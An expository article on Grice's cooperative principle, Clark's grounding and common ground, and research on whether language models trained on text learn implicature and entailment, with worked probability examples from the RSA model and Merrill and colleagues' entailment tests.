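# Grice's cooperative principle and conversational grounding in language models

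## What Grice said about conversation, and how language models are trained

The cooperative principle is an account of how people understand each other in conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice presented it in lectures at Harvard in 1967 and published part of the lectures in 1975. Grice held that people in a conversation expect each other's remarks to serve a shared purpose, and that hearers use this expectation to work out much that speakers leave unsaid. The psychologist Herbert Clark and others later described how people make sure, turn by turn, that they have understood each other.

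Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from text that people wrote for other people. Most of those writers followed Grice's norms or broke them in ways their readers could understand. Researchers need experiments to find out how much of this a model learns and what happens when it has to hold a conversation itself. To understand those experiments, readers need to know Grice's terms, Clark's terms, and roughly how developers train a model.

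### The principle and the maxims

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, began with the old complaint that words like "and", "or" and "some" do not mean in English what their counterparts mean in formal logic. In logic, "some people left early" is true even if everyone left early, but a hearer will normally infer that some people stayed. Some philosophers considered this a flaw in English, and others thought English needed its own logic. Grice thought both groups had misdescribed the facts. He argued that the words can mean exactly what logicians say they mean, and that the extra meaning comes from the conditions under which people converse.

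Grice based those conditions on the observation that the remarks in a conversation are usually connected, and that talk is to some degree a joint effort with a purpose or at least a direction. The participants may settle the purpose at the start or let it drift, and it may be as loose as that of a casual chat, but at every stage some remarks would be out of place. Grice therefore proposed a rough general principle that each contribution should be what the accepted purpose of the conversation calls for at that point. He then set out four groups of more specific norms, called maxims, and borrowed the groups' names from Kant. He gave each group a parallel from practical work to show that the maxims are not peculiar to language.

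| Maxims | What they ask of a speaker | Grice's parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more than it requires | You need four screws, and your helper hands you four, not two or six |
| Quality | Try to say what is true: nothing you believe to be false, and nothing for which you lack adequate evidence | You need sugar for a cake, and your helper does not hand you salt |
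| Relation | Be relevant | While you mix the ingredients, your helper does not hand you a good book, or even an oven cloth |
| Manner | Be clear: avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, be orderly | Your helper lets you see what he is contributing and gets on with it |

Grice doubted whether the second maxim of Quantity belonged on the list, since too much information may only waste time, and where it does mislead, the maxim of Relation may already cover the case. He thought the first maxim of Quality so much more important than the others that one might treat it as a precondition for them. He admitted that "Be relevant" raised problems he found exceedingly difficult, such as how people legitimately change the subject. He also left out norms like politeness, because he had stated the maxims as if people talked only to exchange information as effectively as possible. He conceded that this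 was too narrow, since people also talk to influence and direct each other.

### How a hearer gets from the words to the implicature

An implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying it, which the hearer infers by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. In Grice's best-known example, A is standing beside a car that plainly will not move. B walks up. A says "I am out of petrol", and B replies "There is a garage round the corner." B has said nothing about whether the garage is open. A nevertheless comes to believe that it probably is, and Grice's general recipe for such inferences gives the steps:

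1. B has said that there is a garage round the corner.
2. A has no reason to think that B is refusing to cooperate.
3. The position of a closed garage would be no use to someone without petrol, so B's remark is relevant only if B thinks the garage is open and has petrol to sell, or at least that it may.
4. B can expect A to see this, and has done nothing to stop A from thinking it.
5. So B implicates that the garage is open, or at least may be.

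A will probably do all of this instantly, without noticing the steps. Grice required only that such an argument be available to support the intuition.

The conclusion is weaker than an entailment. One sentence entails another if it cannot be true unless the other is true too. "There is a garage round the corner" entails that there is a garage nearby, so B cannot take that back without contradicting himself. But he can take back the implicature. "There is a garage round the corner, but it shuts at six" is consistent, though A may wonder why B mentioned the garage. Grice called this cancelling. A speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a clause, and sometimes the setting cancels it. The cancellation test also works on the garage example, though Grice stated it for what he called generalized implicatures, which a form of words carries unless something blocks them. For example, "X is meeting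 a woman this evening" suggests that she is not X's wife.

Implicatures can also be vague. Someone asks how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and is told that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker might mean that the friend is likely to give in to temptation, or that his colleagues are treacherous. Where several explanations could make sense of the remark, Grice took the implicature to be the open-ended "either this or that or something similar". Anyone scoring a person's or a program's interpretation as right or wrong therefore has to pick examples in which the context makes one meaning clear.

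### Four ways of failing a maxim

Suppose B knows that the garage closed for good last year, and sends A there anyway with the same words. B is then violating a maxim, because he breaks it quietly and is liable to mislead A. Everything B says is true, but he exploits A's trust that the remark is relevant, so violating a maxim covers misleading as well as lying.

A speaker can also opt out of a maxim by making it clear that he will not cooperate in the way it requires. Grice's example is "I cannot say more; my lips are sealed." The hearer doesn't get the information but knows that the speaker is withholding it.

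Two maxims may also clash. A and B are planning a holiday in France, and A would like to visit a friend, C. A asks where C lives, and B answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." B knows that A needs more detail to plan a route. A can explain the vague answer by supposing that B could not be more specific without saying something he lacked evidence for. B has said less than the maxim of Quantity requires in order to follow the maxim of Quality, and the implicature is that he does not know which town C lives in.

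A speaker flouts a maxim by breaking it so openly that the hearer looks for an implied meaning. In Grice's example, a philosophy teacher writes a reference for a pupil who has applied for a job in philosophy. The letter praises only the pupil's English and his regular attendance at tutorials. The teacher isn't opting out, since he wrote the letter, and he must know more about his own pupil. The reader therefore infers that he thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy but would rather not write it down. Grice explained irony in the same way, as an open breach of the maxim of Quality. When a man says "X is a fine friend" to people who know that X has just betrayed him, they don't take it as praise.

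Flouting a maxim differs from violating it in whether the speaker means the hearer to notice. Grice himself used the verb "violate" loosely, and described flouted maxims too as "violated at the level of what is said". A hearer who notices a flout should keep trusting the speaker and look for the implied meaning, whereas one who notices a violation has reason to stop trusting the speaker.

### A claim about what is reasonable

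Grice was interested in how what people mean differs from what they say, and in showing that hearers can calculate the intended meaning. Readers easily mistake his maxims for etiquette, or for a theory that people are nice to each other, but Davies (2000) points out that Grice never calls interaction cooperative in the dictionary sense of the word.

Grice considered three answers to why a hearer should assume that speakers will follow the principle. The dull one is that people do in fact behave this way. They learned to as children, and stopping would take effort, just as inventing lies takes more effort than telling the truth. For a time he preferred to think of conversation as a sort of unwritten contract, like the one between two people mending a car together. They need to share only the immediate aim, and each may secretly intend to drive off and leave the other stranded. But quarrels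 and letters fit this idea badly, and a speaker who is obscure or irrelevant seems mainly to let himself down.

So Grice settled on a third answer, that anyone who cares about the goals of conversation, such as getting information or influencing other people, has an interest in taking part in conversations that are worthwhile only if the participants broadly follow the principle. On this view, the principle is a norm that is rational for people with a common purpose, not a law that all speech obeys. But Grice wrote, "Whether any such conclusion can be reached, I am uncertain," and attributed his uncertainty to his own unclear understanding of relevance.

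### Do all speakers follow the maxims, and are there really four?

The anthropologist Elinor Keenan argued in 1976 that the maxim of Quantity does not hold among speakers of Malagasy, the language of Madagascar, who regularly tell each other less than they know. A speaker who is asked where her mother is may answer "She is either in the house or at the market", and according to Keenan nobody concludes that she can't be more specific. News is scarce, and having some gives a person prestige for as long as others lack it.

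Prince (1982), in *Grice and Universality*, replied that Keenan should have tested whether hearers draw conclusions when speakers break the maxims, not whether speakers break them. English speakers also break them constantly, and Grice's theory relies on these breaches to explain how people imply things. By Keenan's own account, hearers do draw such conclusions, because withholding news can bring prestige only if the other person notices, and noticing requires some idea of how much a speaker would normally tell.

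Prince made a similar argument about another of Keenan's examples. Asked how to open a door, a speaker replies "If one doesn't open it from the inside, the door won't open." With *p* as "one tries from the inside" and *q* as "the door opens", the speaker has said ¬*p* → ¬*q* (if not *p*, then not *q*). This does not entail *p* → *q*, since it would also be true of a permanently sealed door. But it is logically equivalent to *p* ∨ ¬*q* (either one tries from the inside or the door stays shut). Hearers commonly take "or" to mean "but not both", which is itself a Quantity inference. A hearer who understands from the reply how to open the door has used this inference to rule out "both" and conclude that, for all the speaker knows, the door will open if one tries from the inside.

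The weakness in Prince's argument is that she assumed what the hearer concluded, which Keenan did not report. Her general point still holds. To show that a community lacks the maxim of Quantity, a researcher would have to find people who never take "some people left early" to suggest that others stayed.

In a later challenge, Senft (2008) reports in *The case* that speakers of Kilivila, on the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea, observe neither Quality nor Manner in their default style of talk. They call this style *biga sopa*, which Senft glosses as "joking or lying speech, indirect speech, speech which is not vouched for". By Prince's standard, they seem to suspend Quality by default rather than lack it, because people who can label some speech as not vouched for presumably know what it is to vouch for something. The finding still limits how far one can generalize from English habits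 to other languages.

Anthony Kroch argued in 1972 that Grice's terms are so loose that one can derive almost any proposition as an implicature of almost any other. Prince also mentions this complaint and does not try to refute it. She accepts that Grice supplied the basis for a theory and left the theory itself to others. Linguists have been building formal versions ever since, including the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, a probability model in which speaker and listener reason about each other's choices.

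Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson keep Grice's idea that hearers infer what speakers mean, but drop the cooperative principle and the maxims. Wilson and Sperber's *Relevance Theory* (2004) explains these inferences by relevance alone. A remark is more relevant to a hearer when it yields more worthwhile conclusions and takes less effort to process. Suppose Mary, who dislikes most meat and is allergic to chicken, asks her host what is for dinner. "We are serving chicken" is more relevant to her than "We are serving meat", because she can conclude more from it. It is also more relevant than "Either we are serving chicken or (7² − 3) is not 46", which gives her the same information but requires needless arithmetic. A speaker who openly addresses someone implies that the remark is worth the hearer's attention and is the most relevant one the speaker was willing and able to make. The hearer therefore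 tries the easiest interpretation first and stops at the first one that meets this expectation. This process doesn't require cooperation, because a liar also wants the hearer to think he is worth listening to.

Sperber and Wilson's best evidence is that a person can communicate "I won't tell you" by answering a question with a pointed silence. Grice's account can't explain this, because it lets a hearer find an implicature only by supposing that the speaker is cooperating, and a refusal is not cooperation. The prestige that Keenan described works in the same way, so Prince's defence of Grice relies on a kind of inference that Sperber and Wilson explain better than Grice does. But they go too far in adding that, for Grice, saying too little *invariably* implies that the speaker does not know more. The philosophy teacher in Grice's example says too little, and Grice's explanation depends on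 the teacher knowing more.

Relevance theory may well describe what happens in a hearer's mind better than Grice's four maxims do. The maxims are still useful as names for separate faults. An answer can be relevant but far too long, or short and clear but false, and anyone testing a human or machine speaker will want to distinguish these faults.

### Common ground and grounding

The petrol exchange works because A and B both take for granted, among other things, that garages sell petrol, that cars need it, and that both can see the car can't be driven. Common ground is what partners take for granted and take each other to take for granted. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) shows why the second half of this definition matters. If Betty writes to Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, and separately sends Barney the same message, both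 men know it but neither knows that the other does. If she writes to them jointly, her visit is common ground between them. Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, starts from common belief, which a group has when all of them believe something, all believe that all believe it, and so on without end. He then loosens this requirement, because people can take something for granted for the sake of the conversation without believing it, even as an open pretence. Many sentences rely on common ground through a presupposition, which is something the speaker takes for granted instead of asserting. "Sam does not regret voting for Nader" presupposes that Sam voted for Nader. A hearer who didn't know this will often add it to the common ground without comment, which is called accommodation.

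Stalnaker assumes that people say what they intend to and hear what others say. Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, objects that real speakers hesitate, slip and change their minds, and that real listeners mishear. Grounding is the work partners do to establish that they have understood each other. In a conversation that Clark quotes, Roger asks Nina whether she and her husband have a car. Nina is unsure of the phrase and asks "Have a car?" She answers "No" only after Roger says "Yeah", so the question takes three turns to ask. Nina's clarification question is a grounding act, as are follow-up questions, acknowledgements such as "uh-huh", and repairs of something that went wrong. According to Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, partners stop when they mutually believe that they have understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Clark and Schaefer (1989),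 in *Contributing to Discourse*, call the resulting units of talk "contributions". Computer scientists often use "grounding" in a different sense, for linking words to images or to source documents.

### Pretraining and preference training

A language model gets most of its knowledge of language from pretraining, the first stage of its training. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, where a piece is a word or part of one. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the piece that actually came next slightly more probable. For a text of pieces *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the procedure lowers the sum of −log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁) over all positions *t*, which measures how badly the model predicted the text. Pretraining covers trillions of pieces from books, articles, web pages, forum threads and transcripts.

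The resulting model is good at continuing text but doesn't reliably answer the person who typed it. Developers usually train it next on examples of good answers, then use preference training. People, or other models, compare several answers to the same request, and the training procedure shifts the model toward the kind they rate higher. Often a separate program first learns to predict the raters' choices and then grades far more answers than people could. What the model learns at this stage depends on what the raters prefer.

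A language model in pretraining never takes part in a conversation. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024), a paper on the limits of teaching grounding acts by supervised learning, draws on research that distinguishes addressees, who build an understanding together with the speaker, from overhearers, who only take in the result. Overhearers have no right to interrupt, and some of them, the eavesdroppers, may be listening long after the event. A model in pretraining is one of these late eavesdroppers. If the petrol exchange appears in its training text, the model can learn that "There is a garage round the corner" is a likely reply to a stranded driver. But it doesn't need petrol and can't ask whether the garage is open, and if the driver walked there and found it shut, the text may well not mention it. *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (Fried, Tomlin and colleagues, 2022), whose title uses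 "grounding" in the computer scientists' sense, makes the general point that the text models learn from is only a noisy record of the world, of the situation in which people were talking, and of the effects their words had. That is still true of pretraining text, but it fits finished systems less well than it did in 2022, because many later models also take in images and act through software tools.

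Much of that text contains little grounding. Clark notes that a newspaper reporter gets no feedback while writing and has to guess what readers already know. People who write books and articles are in the same position, so they include in advance the explanations that a listener would have asked for. Forum threads and transcripts do contain clarification questions and repairs, but during pretraining a model only learns to predict them as text, and its own understanding never depends on anyone's reply.

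Preference training is closer to conversation because someone reacts to the model's own words. But the reaction is a grade, often for a single reply, and the rater may have had no use for the answer. A driver who has walked to a garage and found it closed has a much better idea than such a rater of what was wrong with the directions.

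## What text written by cooperative speakers can teach a model

Researchers have long disputed whether a model could learn what words mean from text alone, no matter how much text it was given. Those who think it could point out that writers choose their sentences for reasons. If people mostly say what is true and mostly avoid repeating what readers already know, then which sentence follows which depends partly on what the sentences mean. A program that predicts text very well may therefore have to learn some of that meaning.

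### Bender and Koller's octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning. Form is anything observable about language, such as ink on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that a speaker can use *e* to convey or accomplish. Understanding means getting from *e* to *i*, but text contains only *e*. They also recognise conventional meaning, which stays the same whenever anyone uses the expression, but argue that it too must connect with something outside language, because otherwise nobody could check whether a sentence is true.

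In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is excellent at statistics, and in time it can predict how the second castaway will reply to the first. Then it cuts the cable and replies in the second castaway's place. It handles small talk well. When the first castaway sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus answers "Cool idea, great job!", because that reply used to follow similar messages. She may accept this, but only because she reads meaning into it. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a version of this request, and it generated "You're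 not going to get away with this!"

Bender and Koller also give two narrower cases. In the first, a model learns from all the Java code on a public website, without ever seeing what any program does, and is then asked to run a program. In the second, it learns from English text and a set of photographs, with nothing connecting the two, and is asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They agree that these tests are absurdly unfair, and argue that the unfairness comes from what the training data lack. They also cite research in which Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds by listening to a live speaker but not by listening to recordings.

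The research on children doesn't bear much on what is possible in principle, since a model reads far more text than any child hears and learns from it differently. Bender and Koller themselves noticed a problem with the Java case. Public code includes unit tests, which state what output a piece of code should give for a certain input, and they accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these. They reply that such a learner has more than form, because a human developer must first equip it to recognise the tests. But defining form this way doesn't settle whether a model can work out for itself what a unit test is for. Current chatbots handle questions like the one about the bear sensibly and write working Java, but they are poor evidence for either side. Developers also train them on images, people's ratings and the results of running code, and Bender and Koller limited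 their claim to systems that only predict strings.

The dispute is therefore about how much information the text contains about the speakers' intents. Bender and Koller accept that it contains some, since they describe what the octopus learned as a reflection of the castaways' intents. Finding out how much requires a model of how speakers choose their words.

### From "some" to "not all" in numbers

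Programmers who tried to write Grice's maxims directly into software found them vague and overlapping, as Fried and colleagues recount. The RSA model gets similar behaviour without listing any maxims, by having a speaker and a listener reason about each other. It has three layers:

- A literal listener takes a sentence *u* at face value, rules out the worlds in which it is false, and keeps the remaining ones in proportion to how likely they were before: *L*₀(*w* | *u*) ∝ *P*(*w*) wherever *u* is true.
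- A speaker who knows the world *w* prefers sentences that would lead this listener to it: *S*(*u* | *w*) ∝ *L*₀(*w* | *u*)^α. The rationality parameter α sets how strong the preference is.
- A pragmatic listener works backwards from the sentence to the worlds in which this speaker would have chosen it: *L*₁(*w* | *u*) ∝ *P*(*w*) × *S*(*u* | *w*).

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so at each step one scales the numbers until they add up to 1.

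Suppose either everyone left a party early or only some people did. The two worlds are equally likely, the speaker can say "some people left early" or "all of them left early", and α is 1.

| | Only some left | Everyone left |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener who hears "some" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Literal listener who hears "all" | 0 | 1 |
| Speaker's probability of saying "some" | 1 | 1/3 |
| Speaker's probability of saying "all" | 0 | 2/3 |
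| Pragmatic listener who hears "some" | 3/4 | 1/4 |

If everyone left, a literal listener infers this with probability 1 from "all" and 1/2 from "some", so the speaker says "all" with probability 2/3 and "some" with probability 1/3. If only some left, "some" is the only true option, so the speaker says it with probability 1. A pragmatic listener who hears "some" therefore gives "not all" a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 0.75. A higher α means the speaker favors the more informative word more strongly, which raises this probability to 5/6 when α is 2 and about 0.97 when α is 5. The probability never reaches 1, which fits Grice's point that a speaker can cancel an implicature.

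Three of Grice's four groups of maxims have counterparts here. The speaker never says anything false (Quality) and prefers the more informative sentence (Quantity). Most versions also penalise long or awkward sentences, which covers part of Manner. Relation has no counterpart unless the modeller specifies which question the speaker is trying to answer.

Fried and colleagues name two limits of the model. It assumes that the speaker picks from a fixed list of sentences that both sides know, and researchers have mostly applied it to single turns. The first limit matters even in the party example. If the list also includes "only some of them left early", with no penalty for the extra word, a speaker who knows that some people stayed will say plain "some" only a third of the time, as often as a speaker who knows that everyone left. When the pragmatic listener hears "some", the probability it assigns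 to some people having stayed then falls from 0.75 to 0.5, and the implicature disappears. To restore it, the modeller has to penalize the extra word.

Suppose that many such speakers write about many parties. Three quarters of the texts that contain "some people left early" will come from parties where somebody stayed, and some of those texts will go on to mention the people who stayed. A program that learns from these texts to predict the next sentence will therefore assign a higher probability to a mention of them after "some" than after "all". Most of this effect doesn't depend on informative speakers. If speakers chose at random among the true sentences, the share would still be two thirds, because "some" is the only true option when somebody stayed and one of two when nobody did.

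### Entailment in the text of truthful speakers

William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen proved in 2022 that this kind of trace is enough to recover entailment. Their simplest speaker is *uniformly truthful*. He picks a sentence from those that are true in his world, each with equal probability, and keeps picking until he gets an end mark, which counts as a sentence that is true in every world. This speaker obeys the first maxim of Quality and ignores the others.

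Write *p*(*xy*) for the probability that a text begins with sentence *x* followed by sentence *y*. Then *x* entails *y* exactly when *p*(*xy*) = *p*(*xx*). The proof is short. Let *n*(*w*) be the number of sentences that are true in world *w*, counting the end mark. In a world where *x* is true, the speaker says *x* twice in a row with probability 1/*n*(*w*)². He says *x* and then *y* with the same probability if *y* is true there as well, and with probability 0 if it is false. Averaging over worlds and subtracting gives

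*p*(*xx*) − *p*(*xy*) = Σ *p*(*w*) / *n*(*w*)², summed over the worlds where *x* is true and *y* is false.

As long as every world has some chance of being the real one, every term in this sum is positive, so the sum is zero only if it has no terms. It has no terms when there is no world in which *x* is true and *y* is false, which is the definition of *x* entailing *y*.

Take *x* as "I have two cats" and *y* as "I have a cat", with three equally likely worlds.

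| World | True sentences | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| No cat | "I don't have a cat", end mark | 1/2 |
| One cat | "I have a cat", end mark | 1/2 |
| Two cats | "I have two cats", "I have a cat", end mark | 1/3 |

"I have two cats" is true only in the third world, so *p*(*xx*) = 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27. In that world "I have a cat" is just as likely as the second sentence, so *p*(*xy*) is also 1/27, and the test correctly shows that "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". In the other direction, a speaker can say "I have a cat" twice in two of the worlds, so *p*(*yy*) = 1/3 × (1/4 + 1/9) = 13/108. But "I have a cat" followed by "I have two cats" is possible only in the third world, so *p*(*yx*) is 4/108. These two probabilities differ, so "I have a cat" doesn't entail "I have two cats".

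Someone who had read enough of these texts could work out which sentences follow from which without ever having seen a cat, but they still wouldn't know what a cat is. Replacing "cat" with "dog" in every sentence and every world would leave all the probabilities the same. Bender and Koller can accept the theorem, because entailment relates sentences to each other, while meaning in their sense relates sentences to something outside language. But the theorem does narrow their claim. They allowed that text-trained systems pick up similarity of meaning, which they considered a weak reflection of meaning itself. Knowing entailments is knowing much more than that. "I have two cats" and "I don't have a cat" are similar in most ways, and a hearer who can't tell that they contradict each other won't understand much of what people say.

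### Speakers who avoid wasting words

Nobody talks like the uniformly truthful speaker, who will repeat "I have two cats" as readily as he will say anything else. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen therefore also defined a *Gricean speaker*, who weighs information against cost in the same way as the speaker in the RSA model. Having said *x*, this speaker says *y* next with probability

*p*(*y* | *x*, *w*) ∝ exp(α · *I*(*y* | *x*; *w*) − *c*(*y*)),

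where *c*(*y*) is the cost of saying *y*, and *I* is the information that *y* adds for a literal listener who has already heard *x*. One can measure *I* as the logarithm of the factor by which *y* raises the listener's probability for the true world. If the speaker has two cats, "I have two cats" raises it from 1/3 to 1, which is worth log 3, or about 1.10. "I have a cat" raises it only from 1/3 to 1/2, worth about 0.41. Said after "I have two cats", it raises nothing and is worth 0, but it still costs the effort of saying it. A false sentence is worth minus infinity, so this speaker never says one.

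For the Gricean speaker, comparing *p*(*xy*) with *p*(*xx*) no longer works when *x* and *y* have different costs. The general test, Theorem 2 of the 2022 work, removes the costs by comparing each continuation with simply stopping. With $ for the end mark, *x* entails *y* exactly when

*p*(*xy*) / *p*(*x*$) = *p*(*yy*) / *p*(*y*$).

If *x* entails *y*, then *y* adds no information after *x*, just as it adds none when repeated after itself. Stopping never adds information either, so in both cases the speaker's choice between saying *y* and stopping depends only on the difference in cost. For example, if *y* is "I have a cat" and costs log 2 more than stopping, the speaker is half as likely to say it as to stop, and both ratios are 1/2.

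Taking logarithms turns the equation into a score, which should be zero for entailed pairs:

log *p*(*xy*) − log *p*(*x*$) − log *p*(*yy*) + log *p*(*y*$).

The authors later corrected the claim that *only* entailed pairs score zero. A contradiction scores minus infinity, and a consistent sentence that adds new information can score above zero, so a sentence that almost contradicts *x* may score zero by coincidence.

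Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen also proved a result that holds even if speakers aren't Gricean. Suppose that whenever two candidate sets of meanings give different entailments between sentences, at least one text is more probable under one set than under the other. Then there is a rule for determining entailment from the probabilities of texts. The condition is mild, since what people say surely depends on what their words mean. But the proof doesn't provide the rule or show whether any computer could apply it.

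### How much text the test would need

These theorems are about the true probabilities of texts, which nobody knows. The obvious way to estimate them is to count how often each text occurs in a large collection. For four-word sentences, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimated that about 10¹⁰ training sentences would guarantee a reasonably accurate score, which is roughly as much text as OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. For sentences of just ten words, they estimated about 10¹⁷, ten million times as many. The number grows so fast because individual sentences get rarer as they get longer. They assumed that guessing the next word of English is about as hard as picking one of 20 equally likely words, and under their formula, each extra word multiplies the requirement by 21.

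These amounts would be enough, but a cleverer method might need far less. A language model is such a method, because it can assign sensible probabilities to sentences it has never seen by generalizing from similar ones. But the test needs *p*(*yy*), the probability that somebody says the same thing twice in a row. Such repetitions are rare, so a model can badly misestimate their probabilities and still predict ordinary text well, and training does little to correct the error.

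The method worked in an artificial language. The three researchers simulated Gricean speakers with three possible worlds and seven utterances, and generated up to ten million texts. Across about 1.1 million test pairs, entailed pairs scored much closer to zero on average than other pairs. With the same data, a trigram model, which predicts each utterance from the previous two, separated the pairs better than counting whole texts did, so even a very simple ability to generalize helped.

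### The test on real models comes out backwards

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, applied the test to real models, from small versions of GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They used four large collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment, and five sets they built to isolate particular constructions. For each pair, they computed the score from the model's probabilities and checked whether it separated entailed pairs from the rest.

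It did so better than chance on all four large collections, though far from perfectly. Models that predicted text better also did better on the test. In one model whose training could be followed step by step, the ability rose sharply on three of the collections after about a billion pieces of text. None of these models needed labels for this, so predicting text had apparently taught them something about entailment.

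Merrill and colleagues expected entailed pairs to score lower than consistent pairs that were not entailed, because a Gricean speaker prefers new information to repetition. Instead, entailed pairs scored higher, even after the researchers removed all contradictions from the comparison. When they used a statistical procedure to set the weights of the four terms, most of the signs were also reversed, and the two terms that involve repeating *y* received less weight.

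The constructed sets make it unlikely that word overlap between the two sentences explains all the results, although Bender and Koller describe earlier research in which BERT, another language model, relied on such overlap to do well on one of the same collections. In one constructed set, "Olivia saw Mia" entails "Mia was seen" but not "Olivia was seen", even though each repeats one of the two names. The reversed test favoured the entailed sentences in this set as well.

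The original direction held for "and" and "or", and mostly for numbers. "I saw James" entails "I saw James or Olivia" but not "I saw James and Olivia", and the models found the second continuation more probable. The maxim of Quantity predicts this, because a person who has just said that he saw James has no reason to add that he saw James or Olivia, whereas seeing Olivia too would be new information. The results for "all" and "some" went the other way, but that test is weaker. It compares "Some of the crops failed" with "None of the crops failed" as continuations of "All of the crops failed", and even a speaker with no concern for brevity would avoid the second because it contradicts what he just said.

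The reversed sign is less strange when compared with the scores from the uniformly truthful speaker. For this speaker, *p*(*xy*) can never exceed *p*(*xx*), so entailed pairs get the highest possible score and all other pairs score lower. In the cat example, "I have two cats. I have a cat." scores 0, and reversing the sentences gives log(4/13), or about −1.2. Real models behaved roughly as if they had learned from writers who care about truth and don't much mind redundancy.

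### Why people write what they have already said

Merrill and colleagues measured how often people write redundant sentences. They took six-sentence passages from books, Wikipedia, news, a general question-and-answer site and customer reviews, and looked for cases in which the first five sentences entailed the sixth. They kept only the cases that two entailment classifiers agreed on, then removed the errors by hand. The share of redundant sentences ranged from 0.24% on Wikipedia to 1.88% in one of the news collections. If the speaker's only alternative to each redundant sentence is one equally long sentence with a typical amount of new information, a Gricean speaker should choose the redundant one at most about once in 22,000 times, or 0.005%. Even the Wikipedia rate is about fifty times that, and the true rates are probably higher, since the researchers discarded every case on which the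 classifiers disagreed.

About 44% of the redundant sentences were repetitions. For example, one restaurant customer complained that his beer had come with a lemon in it, then added that it was a lemon, not an orange. Another 36% were summaries or conclusions. One review ended "Fairly disappointed in the oysters" after comparing them unfavourably, in some detail, with those of other restaurants.

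Merrill and colleagues tried to explain the reversed sign with each kind. For repetition, they modelled a speaker who repeats important points in case the listener misses a sentence. They showed that stating *x* several times before *y* would cancel the effect of such repetition, because even an inattentive listener will have noticed *x* after five statements. If repetition caused the reversal, this version of the test should have produced the expected sign, but the sign stayed reversed. The new version did separate the pairs more accurately, but padding the text with blank spaces gave nearly the same improvement, which suggests that the models benefited from the extra computation.

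An account based on explanation looks more promising. A conclusion is easier to take in after the reasons for it, so the effort of processing *y* should depend on what came before. If Δ(*x*, *y*) is the effort that *x* saves the listener in processing *y*, the score gains the extra terms Δ(*x*, *y*) − Δ(*y*, *y*). Sentences that entail a conclusion often explain it too, so this can push the scores of entailed pairs above the others. If the account is right, irrelevant sentences should weaken the effect. For example, "Olivia lives in Paris" should prepare a reader for "Olivia lives in France" less well when "James lives in Tokyo" comes between them. In the largest models, the score fell as the researchers added such distractions. The results in smaller models were inconsistent, and Merrill and colleagues call the evidence weak. They also cannot rule out that the reversal comes from the models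 rather than the writers, because models of this type tend to copy earlier text, which would inflate *p*(*yy*) and distort the score.

If the writers are the cause, the result is more of a problem for the formal Gricean speaker than for Grice. The formal speaker treats everything the listener could already infer as waste. Grice objected only to giving more information than the exchange requires, and he had doubts even about that objection. Readers of a restaurant review want a verdict, so a reviewer who ends with one isn't giving them more than they need, even if they could have inferred it. Writers also have good reason to spell out their conclusions because they get no feedback from their readers.

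Models therefore learn from Gricean speakers only in a loose sense. People's respect for truth leaves a clear trace in text, and models pick it up. Their dislike of redundancy leaves a fainter trace, which shows up in how they use "or" and numbers but is mostly hidden by other habits, such as ending with a conclusion the reader has already drawn. A model trained on this text learns those habits along with the norms.

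### What later models learn from text, and what one sentence leaves out

*Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) adds evidence that meaning takes longer to learn than form. The test sentences used the paired-focus construction, which links two things on a scale. From "She can't boil an egg, let alone cook a dinner", for example, a reader can tell that cooking a dinner is harder. Text-only models with about 400 million parameters learned how to form such sentences and, much later in training, what they imply about the scale. Smaller models, and models trained on about as much language as a person encounters, had clear gaps in both. So a model can learn even a fairly subtle meaning from text alone, but it needs a lot of text to do so.

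Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, approached the dispute from the other end and asked how much of a speaker's intended meaning a reader could possibly recover from the words. They write *M* for the meaning, *U* for the utterance and *C* for the context, which includes both the situation and the earlier conversation. The uncertainty that remains about the meaning once one knows the words splits into two parts:

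*H*(*M* | *U*) = *H*(*M* | *U*, *C*) + *I*(*M*; *C* | *U*).

The first part is ambiguity that remains even for someone who knows the context. It should usually be small, because people mostly understand each other. The second is what the context would tell a reader beyond the words. A standard result of information theory, Fano's inequality, then limits the probability *p* that a reader of the words alone will get the meaning right:

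*p* ≤ 1 − (*H*(*M* | *U*) − *H*₂(*p*)) / log(|*M*| − 1),

where |*M*| is the number of possible meanings and *H*₂(*p*) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*. If an utterance leaves four meanings equally likely, for example, the limit is one in four. More training can't raise it, because the missing information isn't in the utterance.

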